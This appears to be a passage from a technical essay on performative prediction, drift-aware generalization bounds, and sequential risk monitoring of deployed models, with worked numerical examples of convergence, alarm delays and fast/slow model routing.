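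Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin; the numbers here are invented. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true chance is 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X, so raising θ also strengthens the relationship between X and heads. Before release, θ is 0 and the best fit to the data is θ = 0.2, with an average squared error of 0.21. Once that model is released, the true coefficient on X becomes 0.24 and the error falls to 0.194.

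If the sign of the feedback is reversed, so that the true chance is 1/2 + (0.2 − 0.2θ)X, the prediction makes itself less accurate, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers to a road it described as empty. The error is again 0.21 on the old data, but it rises to 0.226 after release. A certificate of 0.22 would therefore hold for the old data but fail from the day of release.

### When retraining settles down

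Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. In the first coin example, each round of retraining sets the new θ to 0.2 + 0.2 × (old θ), which gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, approaching 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call this limit performatively stable, because retraining on the data that the model produces returns the same model. A stable model need not be the best one. Here the performative risk is lowest at θ = 0.167, where it is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point.

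Their main theorem states when retraining reaches a stable point. It needs three constants.

- The loss must curve upwards around its minimum at a rate of at least g, a property called strong convexity.
- The slope of the loss must change by at most b per unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- The data must not respond too strongly to the model. For any two models, the earth mover's distance between the data they produce must be at most κ times the distance between their parameters. (This is the smallest average distance by which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.)

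If κ is less than g/b, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most κb/g. If g = 1 and b = 5, for example, κ must be below 0.2. With κ = 0.18, the factor is 0.9, and 44 rounds reduce the distance to about 1% of what it was. With κ = 0.22, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any κ of g/b or more, there are cases in which retraining never converges, so the condition is tight.

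The sensitivity κ is a new assumed constant, and the company needs it for certificates as well as for retraining. Suppose that the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, and that the new parameters are at a distance d from those of the model that produced the log. By the definition of κ,

risk after release ≤ risk on the old data + L × κ × d.

A PAC-Bayes bound can limit the first term on the right, but someone has to vouch for κ.

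The company could compare the data that two released versions produced. Showing users the two versions at random in the same weeks would also separate feedback from outside drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting drift that a model itself causes. But comparing released versions can only give a lower bound on κ, because κ has to cover all pairs of models, including unreleased ones. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A company that had released θ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have seen identical data each time and might conclude that κ is zero. Retraining would then set θ to 1, the outcome would become 0, and θ would alternate between 1 and 0 forever with further retraining.

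When the company retrains on samples, the guarantee again needs tail assumptions. The finite-sample version of the theorem requires κ < g/(2b) and a finite expectation of exp(μ|x|^a) for some μ > 0 and some a > 1, where x is a data point. The expectation must be finite for the data that every possible model would produce, which excludes every heavy-tailed distribution and even the exponential distribution. Each round needs on the order of 1/(κρ)^m samples, where ρ is the desired distance from the stable point and m is the dimension of a data point. With κρ = 0.1 and m = 10, that is about 10 billion samples, ignoring constants and a logarithm.

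Later work weakens some of these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks better, because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. Some limit on how strongly the data respond to the model is still necessary.

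### A bound with a discrepancy term

Another approach makes no assumption about the cause of the change and includes its size in the bound. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, bound the expected loss on the next observation, given all past observations. They assume the loss is bounded, but they don't assume stationarity or mixing. They note that even a Markov chain is stationary only if it starts in its long-run distribution.

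The average conditional risk, which a martingale argument can bound without a mixing coefficient, describes the past. To get from there to the next conversation, Kuznetsov and Mohri add the discrepancy, which is

the largest value, over all models in the class, of (expected loss on the next observation) − (weighted average of the expected losses on past observations),

where each expected loss is conditional on what came before it. The company chooses the weights, and can give more to recent conversations or to those that resemble the present situation. The discrepancy is zero for independent observations from one distribution. It also ignores changes that don't affect the loss. If customers start to write in Spanish and every version of the assistant answers them equally well, the distribution of questions has changed but the discrepancy is still zero.

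Kuznetsov and Mohri split the discrepancy at the last s observations.

1. The difference between the recent average and the weighted average of the whole log involves only past observations. The company can estimate it from the log, with a margin that has a stated failure probability.

2. The difference between the next observation and the recent average involves an observation that doesn't exist yet. Kuznetsov and Mohri write that it can't be estimated without further assumptions, and they assume that it is small.

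They also give a limit for the second part. If the conditional distribution changes by at most v in total variation from one observation to the next, the second part is at most (s + 1)v/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. For one fixed version of the assistant and equal weights on the last s conversations, the bound becomes

next expected loss ≤ average loss over the last s + √(2 ln(1/δ)/s) + (s + 1)v/2.

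A larger s makes the second term smaller and the third larger. If v is 1 in 100,000, the best s is about 3,900 and the two terms add up to 0.059. If v is 1 in 10,000, the best s is about 840 and they add up to 0.126. The margin grows with the cube root of v, so a tenfold error in v roughly doubles it, which is mild compared with the effect of a wrong variance proxy on confidence. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a lower bound by Barve and Long for learning from drifting data that has the same cube root.

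But v is the largest change at any single step. An overnight software release that alters a tenth of the answers makes v equal to 0.1, which puts the margin above 1 for every s. The company can start a new log when it releases its own software, but it doesn't know when a courier will change its tracking system or when a regime absent from the log, like the stale copy of the database, will begin.

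### Monitoring in place of a single certificate

Since nobody can bound the second part of the discrepancy from past data, one response is to keep measuring after release. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should sound when the risk has risen by more than a preset tolerance, but not when the data change harmlessly.

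1. Before release, score a labelled sample and compute an upper limit on the risk.

2. After release, compute a lower limit on the new risk each time more labels arrive. The limit must come from a bound that holds at all sample sizes at once.

3. Sound the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If the risk never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, no matter how often the company checks. An ordinary confidence limit lacks this property. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a limit based on the central limit theorem and recomputed as data arrived soon produced false alarms more often than its stated level allowed.

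Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor requires a bounded loss and independent observations, but it allows the distribution to drift. Betting-based limits assume that all observations share one mean, so the monitor uses an empirical Bernstein limit when there is drift.

One test of the monitor used a network trained to read clean handwritten digits and then given distorted ones. The tolerance was a 10-point rise in the error rate. Of the distortions tested, only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would also have raised alarms for harmless distortions.

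The monitor avoids variance proxies and mixing coefficients, but its guarantee limits the probability of declaring a safe system risky, whereas a certificate limits the probability of declaring a risky system safe. If no alarm has sounded, the risk may be low, or it may have risen too little or too recently for the monitor to detect.

### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the company's assistant had an error rate of at most 1% at release, and the company wants to detect a rise to 5%. It can use a gambler like the one who bet against a claimed moment bound. Each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's money by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. The answers need not be independent. As long as the chance of an error, given the past, is at most 1%, the expected factor is at most 1, so the company can again sound the alarm when the money reaches 20 times the starting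 amount.

If the error rate is 5%, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413

per conversation. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 3.0/0.0413 ≈ 73 labelled outcomes. The true average is about 87, because the fivefold jumps usually carry the money well past 20. By then the assistant has given about four wrong answers, which cost the company some $40 at $10 each.

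This is fast, but it depends on three conditions that deployment may not meet.

The rise has to be about as large as the gambler expects. If the error rate doubles to 2%, it is still below the break-even point of 2.5%, so the money shrinks on average and the alarm may never sound. A gambler tuned to 2% would detect that rise, but only after about 770 outcomes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the risk has risen.

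The change also has to come early. After 10,000 conversations with an error rate of 1%, the gambler's money has fallen to about e⁻²⁴⁷, and recovering it at an error rate of 5% would take about 6,000 more conversations. The drift version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor is similarly slow to respond because it tests the average risk since release. If the error rate jumped to 50% after 9,000 conversations at 1%, the true average would still need 800 more conversations to pass 5%.

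The usual remedy is to start a new gambler at every conversation and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the limit. False alarms are then certain to happen eventually, so the guarantee instead covers the average time until one. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a theorem by Lorden that this average is at least 1/δ, which is only 20 conversations if the limit is 20 units. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 conversations requires a limit of 10,000 units, and detecting the rise to 5% then takes about 223 outcomes instead of 73.

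Finally, the labels have to arrive promptly. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day, and the company learns of a wrong answer a week later, when the wrong parcel arrives. While the company waits for the labels that trigger the alarm, the assistant holds another 7,000 conversations and gives another 350 wrong answers, which cost $3,500. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to shorten detection times with the same kind of control over false alarms, but some harm still occurs before the alarm.

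Feedback can corrupt the labels as well. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the useful alert will be recorded as a false alarm.

### An accident has to happen before a monitor can count it

A rise in the probability of the $100,000 wholesale accident is harder to detect in time. Suppose the company has claimed that the accident happens in at most 1 in 10 million conversations, and the true probability has risen to 1 in 100,000. A gambler whose bets are tuned to this change multiplies the money by 100 at the first accident, which is usually enough to set off the alarm. But that accident comes after 100,000 conversations on average, and it loses the company $100,000.

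The company could instead monitor an earlier and more frequent event, such as the assistant's attempts to open a wholesale order. This would help only if someone had anticipated the accident and knew which steps lead to it. That person could also remove the assistant's permission to confirm such orders, which would prevent the loss instead of detecting it.

### A guarantee for any stream of queries

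Some systems adjust themselves as evidence arrives. In *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a service with a slow, expensive model that reasons at length and a fast, cheap one that doesn't. The fast model answers every query and outputs a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the service usually keeps the fast answer, and otherwise it calls the slow model. The loss, between 0 and 1, measures how much worse the fast answer is than the slow one.

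The service learns this loss only when it calls the slow model, so it also calls the slow model on a small random share of the easy queries and gives those results more weight. A result it observes with probability 0.1 counts ten times.

For each candidate threshold, a gambler bets that the threshold is safe, meaning that its risk is at most some limit. If the threshold is unsafe, the gambler's money is a supermartingale and is unlikely to grow much, so the service can use a threshold once its gambler has made enough money. This reverses the role of the alarm. The service uses the slow model by default and needs evidence of safety before it uses the fast one, so a long period without an alarm isn't enough.

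If the queries are independent draws from one distribution, the risk stays within the limit at all times with the stated probability. In an experiment with a limit of 0.08, the service called the slow model for 19% of queries and used 41% fewer tokens. In another experiment, where queries became harder over time, the adaptive method kept the risk below its limit, but a threshold fixed in advance on easier queries did not.

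Yu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for any stream of queries, even one chosen by an adversary. It requires the service to put a prior over the candidate thresholds and to require a gambler to have more money when its threshold has less prior weight. With 100 equally weighted thresholds and a failure probability of 0.1, each gambler needs 1,000 units instead of 10.

This guarantee contains no mixing coefficient or limit on drift, but the quantity it bounds, like the average conditional risk, is an average over the past. It is the risk that today's threshold would have had on the queries so far, with each query weighted by the size of the gambler's bet at the time, so queries on which the gambler bet nothing don't count. The loss is also measured relative to the slow model, so if both models start to give the same wrong answers, the measured loss is zero.

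Yu and colleagues suggest using the simpler rule for independent queries in practice, even when the data drift, because it calls the slow model less often and kept the risk under control in their experiments. The theorem for that rule assumes that the queries do not drift, so an operator who uses it on drifting data is relying on those experiments.
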